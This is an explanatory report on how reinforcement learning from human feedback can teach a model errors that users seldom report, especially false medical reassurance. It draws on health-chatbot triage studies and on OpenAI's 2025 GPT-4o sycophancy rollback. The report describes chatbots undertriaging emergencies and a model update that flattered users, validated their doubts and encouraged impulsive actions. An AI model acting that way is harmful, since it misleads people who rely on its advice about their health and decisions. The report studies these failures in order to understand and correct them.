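# Learning from human feedback when one kind of model error is never observed

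## How human feedback trains a model and how an error can escape it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write it down as a rule. The method corrects a model only for mistakes that show up in the judgments, and some mistakes rarely do. One of these is false reassurance, which means telling someone that a matter is safe, correct or not urgent when it is not. A chatbot that wrongly tells a sick person to wait a few days may receive thanks and no complaint, even if the person later gets worse. If the training data contains almost no sign of these mistakes, the model can learn that they are harmless, or even that they are good answers.

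### From judgments to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the training into three steps. Developers first take a language model that only continues text and train it on example conversations until it answers questions. They then collect human judgments of answers, called preference data, and use them to train a reward model. The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a small added part that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

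The judgments come from paid raters and from ordinary users. As Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, explains, the commonest format is a choice between two answers to one prompt, but developers also collect ratings from 1 to 5 and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that many products offer. For comparisons, most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

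P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real choice, so a confident wrong prediction receives a large penalty.

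The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. A comparison therefore can't show that both answers are wrong. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown. If both answers wrongly tell the patient to wait, the clearer or kinder one is chosen, and its score rises relative to the other.

### Why noise fades and bias stays

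Human judgments contain many mistakes, but most of the random ones do little damage. Suppose careful raters would pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and someone replaces a quarter of their choices with coin flips. The better answer now wins 72.5% of the time. The score gap that fits the data shrinks from about 1.39 to 0.97, but it still favours the better answer, and the reward model will learn it with enough comparisons. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on partly randomised labels still scored well above chance on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores about 0.5. They scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random and 0.757 with half random, and fell to 0.532 only when every label was random.

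An error that many judges share behaves differently, because it moves the average that the reward model is fitted to. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a small case. If a fifth of the judgments come from conditions that raise the preference for one answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference moves from 0.50 to 0.53, and the fitted score gap moves by about 0.12. The last training step then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. The paper's proposed source of bias, psychological strain among raters, remains a hypothesis without direct evidence, but the arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

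More data does not remove such a bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward model, so sampling error plays no part. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward favours agreement, on average, exactly when the raters' log-odds do. Adding raters with the same bias only makes the estimate of that bias more precise.

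Shapira and colleagues also looked for the effect in public reward models. They took prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and compared the scores. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they used the reward model to select the best of several answers, increasing the number of candidates raised agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. Whether optimisation improves or worsens a model therefore depends on whether the reward favours the correct reply.

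### Which mistakes a user discovers

This kind of tilt can arise even with an unbiased judge, when people report one kind of mistake and not another. For example, if a model has to either warn or reassure a user, what the user is likely to learn depends on which it does.

| Answer | Reality | What the user is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A problem exists | A check confirms it |
| Warning | No problem exists (false alarm) | A check finds nothing, and the user knows the trouble was for nothing |
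| Reassurance | No problem exists | Nothing happens |
| Reassurance | A problem exists (false reassurance) | Nothing happens at first; harm may appear later, and the user may never trace it to the answer |

The difference comes from what people do next. People who get a warning see a doctor or seek a second opinion, which produces evidence about whether the warning was right. People who are reassured skip that check, so they can't tell a correct reassurance from a false one when they have the chance to press a feedback button. Statisticians use the term selective labels for cases like this, where an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the true outcome.

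There are exceptions. A programmer who is wrongly told that a piece of code works will find out on running it, and a user who ignores a false alarm may never learn that it was false. The useful quantity is therefore the observation probability, which is the chance that a given kind of error produces corrective feedback (a recorded signal to the training process that an answer was wrong).

Suppose a model gives 1,000 warnings and 1,000 reassurances, and 100 of each are wrong. If users report half of the false alarms but only one in a hundred of the false reassurances, the records will hold about 50 complaints about warnings and one about reassurances. A reward model trained on these complaints without correcting for the difference in reporting will treat warnings as fifty times as likely to be wrong, even though the two error rates are equal and the false reassurances may well do more harm.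 The last training step then makes the model reassure more often, including when it should warn, and users seldom report these new errors.

### Silence, approval and discarded records

An error can fail to produce corrective feedback in three ways, and a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

Users usually give no feedback on an answer. In a study of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found thumbs feedback on about 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Dissatisfied users often have an easier option than reporting the problem. One participant quoted in *Feedback by Design* (2026) said of a poor answer, "I just reprompt it, it's easier", and others found it hard to explain what was wrong. Satisfied users often say nothing because they end the conversation once they have what they need. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*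 (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages. Silence is therefore weak evidence of either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that some answers are more likely than others to provoke a reaction, so the recorded reactions are not a fair sample. Developers can ask for more feedback, or estimate how often people stay silent and correct for it.

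Users may also approve of a wrong answer, recording false feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic, and found above-baseline rates of thumbs-up for conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. This evidence is indirect, because a disempowering conversation need not contain a factual error, but it shows that people can approve in the moment of interactions they might later regret. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, any misconception behind the question carries over into the rating. More feedback from the same users will not help in such cases, and correcting for users who give no feedback makes the problem worse. If only one user in fifty reacts and the correction counts each reaction fifty times, one mistaken thumbs-up counts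 as fifty. The developer instead needs a better-informed judge or a later check on how things turned out.

The remaining possibility is that someone reports the error but the data pipeline loses the report. Pipelines discard a lot of data for ordinary reasons. Lambert describes contracts in which buyers expect to throw out much of the early data for poor quality, and thinks it likely that developers spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. Engineers also lose information when they simplify records. Some early projects asked raters for a judgment on an eight-point scale, then kept only which answer had won. These losses don't target reports of false reassurance, but a filter could easily do so, for instance by dropping complaints that arrive after a conversation has closed. This is comparatively easy to fix, because the developer already receives the evidence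 and only needs to keep and use it. Neither new raters nor a statistical correction would recover reports that the filter keeps deleting.

### Data missing at random, and not at random

Silence is the case that statisticians know best, under the heading of missing data. Their central distinction has a confusing name. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain it with blood pressure readings in health records. Doctors measure older and sicker patients more often, so the records overstate the average pressure. But suppose that, among people of the same age and with the same history of heart disease, those with a reading and those without have similar pressures. The data are then *missing at random*: other recorded facts fully account for the difference between what is there and what is absent. (Data are missing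 *completely* at random if no such difference exists to begin with.)

Body mass index is a harder case. A doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh the patient and record the result, so even among patients who are alike in all other recorded respects, the missing values tend to be lower than the recorded ones. These data are *missing not at random*, because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

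Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formally define "missing at random" in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. Data are missing at random if the probability of each pattern of gaps, given the values observed under that pattern, does not depend on the values missing under it. As Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress, no one can confirm this from the data set alone, because the test would require the missing values. Any argument that data are missing at random has to rely on knowledge of how the gaps arose.

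For a chatbot, the missing value is whether the answer was right. This value would be missing at random if, among answers alike in topic, wording and everything else on record, wrong ones drew a verdict as often as right ones. Complaints almost inevitably fail this condition, because people complain about answers they have found to be wrong. The users whom false reassurance harms most may also be the least able to report it.

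A separate condition, overlap (also called positivity), requires every kind of case to have a nonzero chance of entering the record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show that this is demanding for text because, taken literally, it would require every user to have some chance of judging every possible combination of prompt and answers. In practice, a given pair of texts often has one judge at most, and nearly all possible texts have none. A reward model can generalise only if a smaller set of underlying features, such as tone or factual correctness, determines the judgments, and if the data contain all combinations of those features. Some combinations are rare. For example, complete answers are seldom short, which makes it hard to learn how people value completeness and brevity separately. Answers that are calm in tone, wrong in substance and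 marked as wrong by their readers may be similarly rare.

### Counting each report more than once

The standard correction for uneven observation is inverse probability weighting. It weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed, so that the case also represents similar ones that went unobserved. Survey researchers do the same when they give extra weight to groups they undersampled, as *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* points out. Adding up 1/p over a set of reports gives an estimate of the total number of errors, where p is the chance that a user reports an error of that kind.

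Each of the 100 false alarms has a probability of 0.5 of drawing a report. About 50 reports arrive, each counts double, and the estimate comes out near 100. For the 100 false reassurances, the probability is 0.01. One report is expected, and it counts as 100, so the method is still right on average, but any single estimate is nearly useless. There is a 37% chance that no report arrives and the estimate is zero, a 37% chance that it is 100, and otherwise it is 200 or more. *Normalized Augmented Inverse Probability Weighting with Neural Network Predictions* gives the general rule that one weighted case has a variance of 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of a report. For 100 independent errors, the standard deviation is therefore 10 when p is 0.5 and about 100 when p is 0.01.

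Having more errors helps with this problem. With 10,000 errors instead of 100, the same low reporting probability p yields about 100 reports, and the standard deviation falls to a tenth of that number. But more errors don't correct a wrong value of p, and the number of reports alone isn't enough to determine p, so it has to come from another source. For example, we would expect 50 reports from 100 errors if p were 0.5, and also from 5,000 errors if p were 0.01.

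Hospital data show the instability in practice. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026) used weighting to correct for doctors ordering certain blood tests for some patients and not for others. For BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, 626 episodes of care had an estimated probability below 0.01 of including the test, and only three included it. Weighting raised the estimated rate of positive results from 9.28% to 10.87%. Capping the most extreme weights, a common precaution, lowered it to 8.54%, below the uncorrected rate. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* found in 1,000 simulated data sets that capping steadies the estimates but biases them, because it reduces the influence of the rare cases that carry information about the thinly observed group.

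If an error has zero probability of being observed, it cannot be given a weight, because that would require dividing by zero. A larger data set doesn't help, since no reports arrive however many such errors the model makes. Someone has to raise the probability by checking answers that drew no complaint.

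## Health chatbots that tell a sick person to wait

False reassurance can do serious harm in medicine, and many people now ask a chatbot before a doctor. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or another provider. For them, the chatbot's answer acts as triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, and overtriage means recommending more urgent care than a patient needs.

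### A reassured user and an alarmed one

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had short episodes of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who performed the procedure called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they came back. When they did, he asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. He had already thought of a stroke and was hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. ChatGPT answered that visual disturbances were possible after the procedure and usually passed on their own, though he should tell his doctor. Relieved, he stayed at home. About 24 hours later a third episode began and he called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischemic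 attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a full stroke. He went home two days later without lasting damage.

This error would probably never have produced corrective feedback. The answer relieved the man, so he had no reason to complain and some reason to press thumbs-up. He knew what had happened by the time he reached hospital, but he still described the answer as a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and the doctors' explanation as partly incomprehensible, so a follow-up survey would also have recorded approval.

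An expert reading the exchange might also have approved the answer. The man had asked whether visual disturbances were possible after the procedure, and they are. The chatbot's error was an omission. When Saenger and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly whether the symptoms could be a stroke, it urged immediate care. The first doctor had also been reassuring, so the chatbot was not the only cause of the delay. The brain scans showed no damage, and without a third episode, probably nobody would have connected the answer with a missed diagnosis.

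A lawsuit filed on 22 July 2026 alleges a much longer delay. Scott Winters, a former pastor, says ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), the complaint alleges that he consulted the chatbot for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It allegedly told him to rest in a recliner and to treat the problem as serious only after eight to ten more episodes. Winters says in a press release from his lawyers that ChatGPT wrongly explained away six weeks of serious symptoms (Tech Justice Law, *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*). OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never substitute for medical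 care (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026).

These are one side's allegations. If they are accurate, the usage records from those months would show a user who kept coming back, as a satisfied user would. Advice to wait for eight more episodes would also have delayed the point at which he could find out it was wrong.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) presented invented patients to OpenAI's consumer health tool. One patient was 24, had had a sore throat for three days, had a temperature of 99.5 °F and could eat and drink. The researchers' physicians judged that this person could stay at home, but the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers. If a real user were alarmed by that advice and followed it, and a throat swab came back negative, the user would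 have lost a morning and perhaps paid a bill. Within a day or two of the advice, the user would also know which answer was responsible and could go back to the chat and say so.

Many false alarms still go unreported, because many people ignore warnings. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch study of a smartphone app in which 60% of overtriaged users intended to follow the advice. It also describes an American study in which 53% of the patients whom a COVID-19 tool directed to emergency care did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. People who stay home get no test result to complain about, and some who do get one will just be glad that nothing was wrong.

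Whether either user's reaction can reach a training set also depends on the product. OpenAI states that it does not use conversations in ChatGPT Health to train its foundation models, which rules out the most direct way for a reaction to reach them. The company has other sources of correction. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI used feedback from early testers to refine the feature, and that physicians help train and evaluate it. According to an OpenAI announcement quoted by Digital Health Insights, more than 260 physicians have given feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times.

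A physician can judge an answer without waiting for the patient to get worse, so this kind of feedback can catch both errors. But Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, point out that HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, penalises unsafe advice only if clinicians have listed it in advance as unsafe for that question, so a dangerous answer that nobody anticipated goes unpenalised.

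### How unequal observation moves the warning threshold

In a simple case, we can work out how user feedback affects a model that does train on it. Suppose the model estimates a probability p that the user has a serious problem, and must either warn or reassure them. Let c be the loss from an error and q the probability that the error is observed, and let silence from the user count as zero loss.

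A warning is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average penalty that reaches the record is (1 − p) × q(alarm) × c(alarm). For a reassurance, it is p × q(reassure) × c(reassure). Training favours whichever answer has the smaller recorded penalty, so the model learns to warn when p is above

q(alarm)c(alarm) / [q(alarm)c(alarm) + q(reassure)c(reassure)]

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a false reassurance 100. The threshold then depends on the observation probabilities as follows.

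| q for false alarms | q for false reassurance | The model warns above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0 | It never warns |

The first row gives the right policy for these costs. The second row has the same threshold, even though 60% of both kinds of error are missed, because the observation probabilities affect the threshold only through their ratio. In the fourth row, false alarms are 40 times as likely as false reassurances to reach the record, so a false reassurance appears to cost only 2.5 times as much as a false alarm, rather than 100 times.

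The values of q are illustrative, but such a gap could plausibly arise. False alarms would have a q of 0.4 if 60% of users went for a check and two thirds of those reported the result. False reassurances would have a q of 0.01 if a fifth of users came to noticeable harm, half of those connected it with the answer, and a tenth of those reported it. Real reporting rates are probably far lower. Dividing both values of q by 100 would leave the threshold at 29%, but training would push the model towards it less strongly because the recorded penalties would be smaller.

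If 1,000 users each have a 10% risk, a model that reassures them all gives 100 false reassurances. These do 10,000 units of harm, but only one is expected to be reported, so the record shows 100 units. A model that warns them all gives 900 false alarms, which do 900 units of harm, and 360 of them are reported, so the record shows 360 units. Reassurance therefore appears to do less than a third as much harm as warning, when it actually does about eleven times as much.

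The formula assumes that each report records how much harm the error did, but a thumbs-down is the same click for a wasted morning and a missed embolism. If every report counts as 1, the threshold is 50% even when users report every error, and it rises to 98% with the observation probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01. A developer who collects more complaints without recording how serious they are would fix only part of the problem.

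The other assumption, that correct answers earn no credit, has the opposite effect. Someone whom a chatbot sends to hospital in time may well return to thank it. Draelos and colleagues mention a claim that ChatGPT saved a man's life by sending him to an emergency department with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle. If each correct warning earned an average recorded credit of 4, the model would warn whenever the risk exceeded 9%, even if no false reassurance were ever reported. The result in the last row, that the model never warns, therefore holds only where feedback consists of complaints. Thanks for reassurance raise the threshold again, and people can be thankful for reassurance that is wrong, as the man with double vision would have been.

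### What a test of ChatGPT Health found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January. They wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 clinical scenarios in 21 areas of medicine. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They collected 960 responses by running each vignette 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the prompt included a remark such as a friend's opinion that the symptoms were nothing serious.

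Three physicians used clinical guidelines and their own judgment to decide the correct level of urgency for each vignette. They accepted two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes and only one for the other half. The main results come from the vignettes with one correct level.

| Care the patient needed | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
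| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health undertriaged the patient in 33 of the 64 emergency responses (51.6%), each time recommending seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overtriaged the patient in 83 of the 128 responses (64.8%) for cases that could have been managed at home. Most of those 83 responses recommended a scheduled visit, which was one level too high, and none sent the patient to an emergency department.

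The emergency figure is based on four vignettes that cover only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The other five come from the version of the ketoacidosis case that included laboratory results. Sixteen variations on one asthma patient are much weaker evidence about emergencies in general than sixteen different patients would be. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health made no undertriage errors in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies and fails where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

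The written explanations support that reading. In the asthma case, one explanation described mildly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation but played it down on the grounds that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and the patient could still speak in full sentences. A patient would have trouble spotting the flaw because the answer mentions the warning sign and gives a plausible reason to discount it.

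Extra medical data did not reliably help either. It cut overtriage of nonurgent cases from 95.3% to 34.4%. Undertriage of emergencies was higher with the data (56.2%) than without it (46.9%), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a patient who had thought about taking pills, but in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results. It appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. A user who doesn't see a banner can't know that one should have appeared, so this failure is also unlikely to draw a complaint.

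### Why the answer format matters

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object to the way the test elicited its answers. The prompt required the model to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. Real users don't talk to chatbots like that. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one variant of each of the 60 published vignettes through six leading models in four formats. The results for the four emergency vignettes were as follows.

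| Wording and answer format | Undertriage | Asthma, symptoms only: sent to emergency department | Ketoacidosis, symptoms only: sent to emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one of four letters | 17% | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Original wording, free answer | 35% | 1 of 6 | 1 or 5 of 6 |
| Patient-style wording, free answer | 50% | 0 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Patient-style wording, one of four letters | 21% | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

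The table gives two counts where the two AI judges that converted free answers into letters disagreed. The judges put every free answer they scored as undertriage in the category of care within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers were conditional. For ketoacidosis, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded this advice as a failure to send the patient to emergency care. A physician who reviewed two of the sampled answers to these vignettes considered them appropriate and safe.

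The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma description, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges score it, because each format produces a new response.

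The reply gives good reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use, but it does not show that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models through a programming interface because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In the published data, ChatGPT Health undertriaged one of the four emergencies on the single variants they used, which is the fairest comparison with their 17%.

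The asthma case described only by symptoms also remains a problem in every format. ChatGPT Health itself undertriaged this patient in 15 of 16 responses. The dispute is partly medical. Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that no experienced clinician would delay care for the cases their test undertriaged, while the reply's reviewing physician did not agree that the asthma cases required an emergency department. Patients can hardly be expected to report the advice as an error when doctors disagree on whether it was one.

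Anyone who turns complaints into training data faces the same problem in labeling them. "Get seen today, and go to emergency if your ketones are high" may be sound advice for a patient with a meter, but it may dangerously delay care if the patient misreads the meter. A reward model given only the first answer and a thumbs-down can't distinguish these cases.

### Which way the errors lean

Neither study shows that user feedback caused these errors, because both tested finished systems without comparing versions trained with and without user reactions. A simple drift towards reassurance also does not explain the high overtriage rate well. If training had only made ChatGPT Health less likely to warn people, it should have told too many people at every level of urgency to wait, but it recommended an unnecessary doctor's visit in nearly two thirds of nonurgent cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues think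 its recommendations tend towards the middle of the urgency scale, and suggest that very mild and very severe cases may be too rare in the training data.

The observation argument could be extended to explain this result, though only as a guess made after seeing it. Of the four levels of urgency, "see a doctor in a day or two" may draw the fewest complaints, since it neither dismisses a sick person nor sends a healthy one to hospital. A model trained to avoid complaints might therefore learn to give that answer. Without the training records, this explanation is no better supported than the one based on rare cases.

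Chatbots lean clearly towards caution in psychiatric cases. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 15 chatbots 112 invented cases. In 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%, with a wide confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%), the chatbots recommended less urgent care than the case needed. Of all 786 errors, 763 (97.1%) were recommendations for more urgent care than needed. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings, but other companies' models leaned the same way.

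This study also gives some support for describing a chatbot by its warning threshold. The 15 chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in a similar order and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. When Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot and applied it to reworded versions of the same cases, accuracy improved without an increase in missed emergencies. So a model can judge relative urgency fairly well and still have its threshold in the wrong place, which is the kind of error that unequal observation would produce. Here, though, the threshold was too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that safety training may have made the models overcautious, or that the training text contains too many stories of people getting worse.

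A model's threshold for recommending care can also move for reasons unrelated to feedback. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 patient messages and scored what each answer told the patient to do. Without special instructions, the models failed to recommend needed professional care in 6% to 79% of cases, depending on the model. They then added a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. For Claude Opus 4.7, missed care fell from 28.8% to 4.8%, while unnecessary recommendations of care rose from 34.1% to 48.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the other way, with missed care rising from 6.2% to 17.8% and unnecessary recommendations falling from 61.8% to 35.0%. A length limit may have cut off about 9% of answers, but that is very unlikely to explain changes this large.

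If one line of instructions can shift the threshold that far, a finished product's threshold is weak evidence about the feedback used to train it. A developer could test the effect of feedback directly by giving the same cases to a model before and after training on user reactions. If the observation argument is right, the model should reassure more often at the same level of risk after training, but still rank the cases by urgency in about the same order.

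### What reports after release can reveal

Draelos and colleagues expect that many emergencies missed by a chatbot will never be reported to developers or regulators, because after a catastrophe it is unlikely that anyone will search the patient's chat history. In their study, physicians rated 888 answers that four chatbots had given to 222 patient questions in late 2024, and judged between 5% and 13% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Only one physician rated the answers to each question, and the models are now old. Still, a rate that high suggests there may be far more harmful answers than the handful that have become public through case reports or lawsuits.

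The errors that become public are unrepresentative. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) draws on 1,331 incidents involving children from three public databases, and warns that this method favours acute, alarming and legally visible events. Harm that builds up slowly rarely produces a single event to report. Every incident also came through a third party, such as a journalist, a regulator or someone bringing a lawsuit. A false reassurance may therefore become public only if somebody other than the user notices the harm, finds the conversation and considers it worth pursuing.

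By then it may be too late to correct the model concerned. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports a mother's allegation that ChatGPT gave her son false information and did not actively encourage him to seek help as his risk grew. OpenAI replied that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available. A developer can still learn from such a case, but only if it keeps the conversation and checks newer models for the same error.

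Even experts who notice errors do not always report them. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) examines doctors' feedback on software that drafts notes of their consultations. These doctors know what the patient said and can recognise a mistake, but some correct the note without reporting it. Patients asking a chatbot about their symptoms lack medical training and have no draft to correct, so their silence is even weaker evidence that an answer was safe.

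Formal studies could fill some of this gap, but few exist. Alamoudi and colleagues searched for studies published from 2015 to November 2025 that followed real patients using AI triage tools in primary care, and found four. All of the tools used fixed rules or decision trees rather than machine learning or a generative model, so the results may not apply to chatbots. Undertriage ranged from 2% to 17.2%. Definitions varied so much that the study with the highest undertriage rate also had the highest rate of "safe" triage, 97.6%, because it counted many less-urgent recommendations as safe.

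Alamoudi and colleagues state that no study reported serious adverse events attributable to AI triage, but their summary of the evidence lists adverse events as "not assessed" for all four studies. None followed patients over time. Treating the absence of reported harm as evidence of safety would repeat the mistake of training a reward model to count missing feedback as success.

The American COVID-19 study judged its tool by what patients did next, so it could miss errors when patients followed the tool's advice. It counted patients as having needed emergency care if they visited an emergency department within 48 hours. Sixteen patients did, and the tool had recommended emergency care to 14 of them, a detection rate of 87.5%. But a patient who stayed at home after the tool wrongly told them to would not be among the 16, and the study would count that patient as correctly triaged. This measure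 will miss more of a tool's false reassurances when patients trust the tool more.

Alamoudi and colleagues suggest a reporting system for near misses, like those in primary care. It would help with errors that somebody notices, for example when a doctor learns that a patient delayed a visit on a chatbot's advice. It would raise the observation probability most if doctors routinely asked patients who sought care late what a chatbot had told them, since patients may not mention it unprompted. It would still miss people who never reach a doctor or who recover by luck. To count them, someone would have to contact users after a reassuring answer, as screening programmes follow patients after a clear result, or have experts check a sample of answers that drew no complaint.

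## Two products trained on user reactions: ChatGPT and Cursor's coding agent

Tests of a finished chatbot cannot show how user feedback changed it, but two companies have described products that they trained on user reactions and then had to repair. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users approved of bad answers, and OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its coding agent on programmers' reactions, but its data pipeline discarded the evidence of failure. The company found that the agent was issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably fail.

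### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

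The new signal was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably made the sycophancy worse. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

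Changes that look harmless one at a time can do this in combination. OpenAI's account gives no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a candid reply scores one point above a flattering one on the primary signal and two points below it on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal gets 20% of the total weight, the candid reply still leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. A different change, which cuts the candid reply's lead on the primary signal from 1 point to 0.4, would also leave it ahead by 0.4 on its own. With both changes, the candid reply's lead becomes 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 2 = −0.08, so training favours flattery.

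Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new model and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The launch process did not include a test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good evaluation and A/B results, and it decided to release the model.

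For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the winning candidate, known internally as HH, beat its rivals on users' preferences and on how often people came back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss that problem.

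The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately began to complain of absurd praise. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

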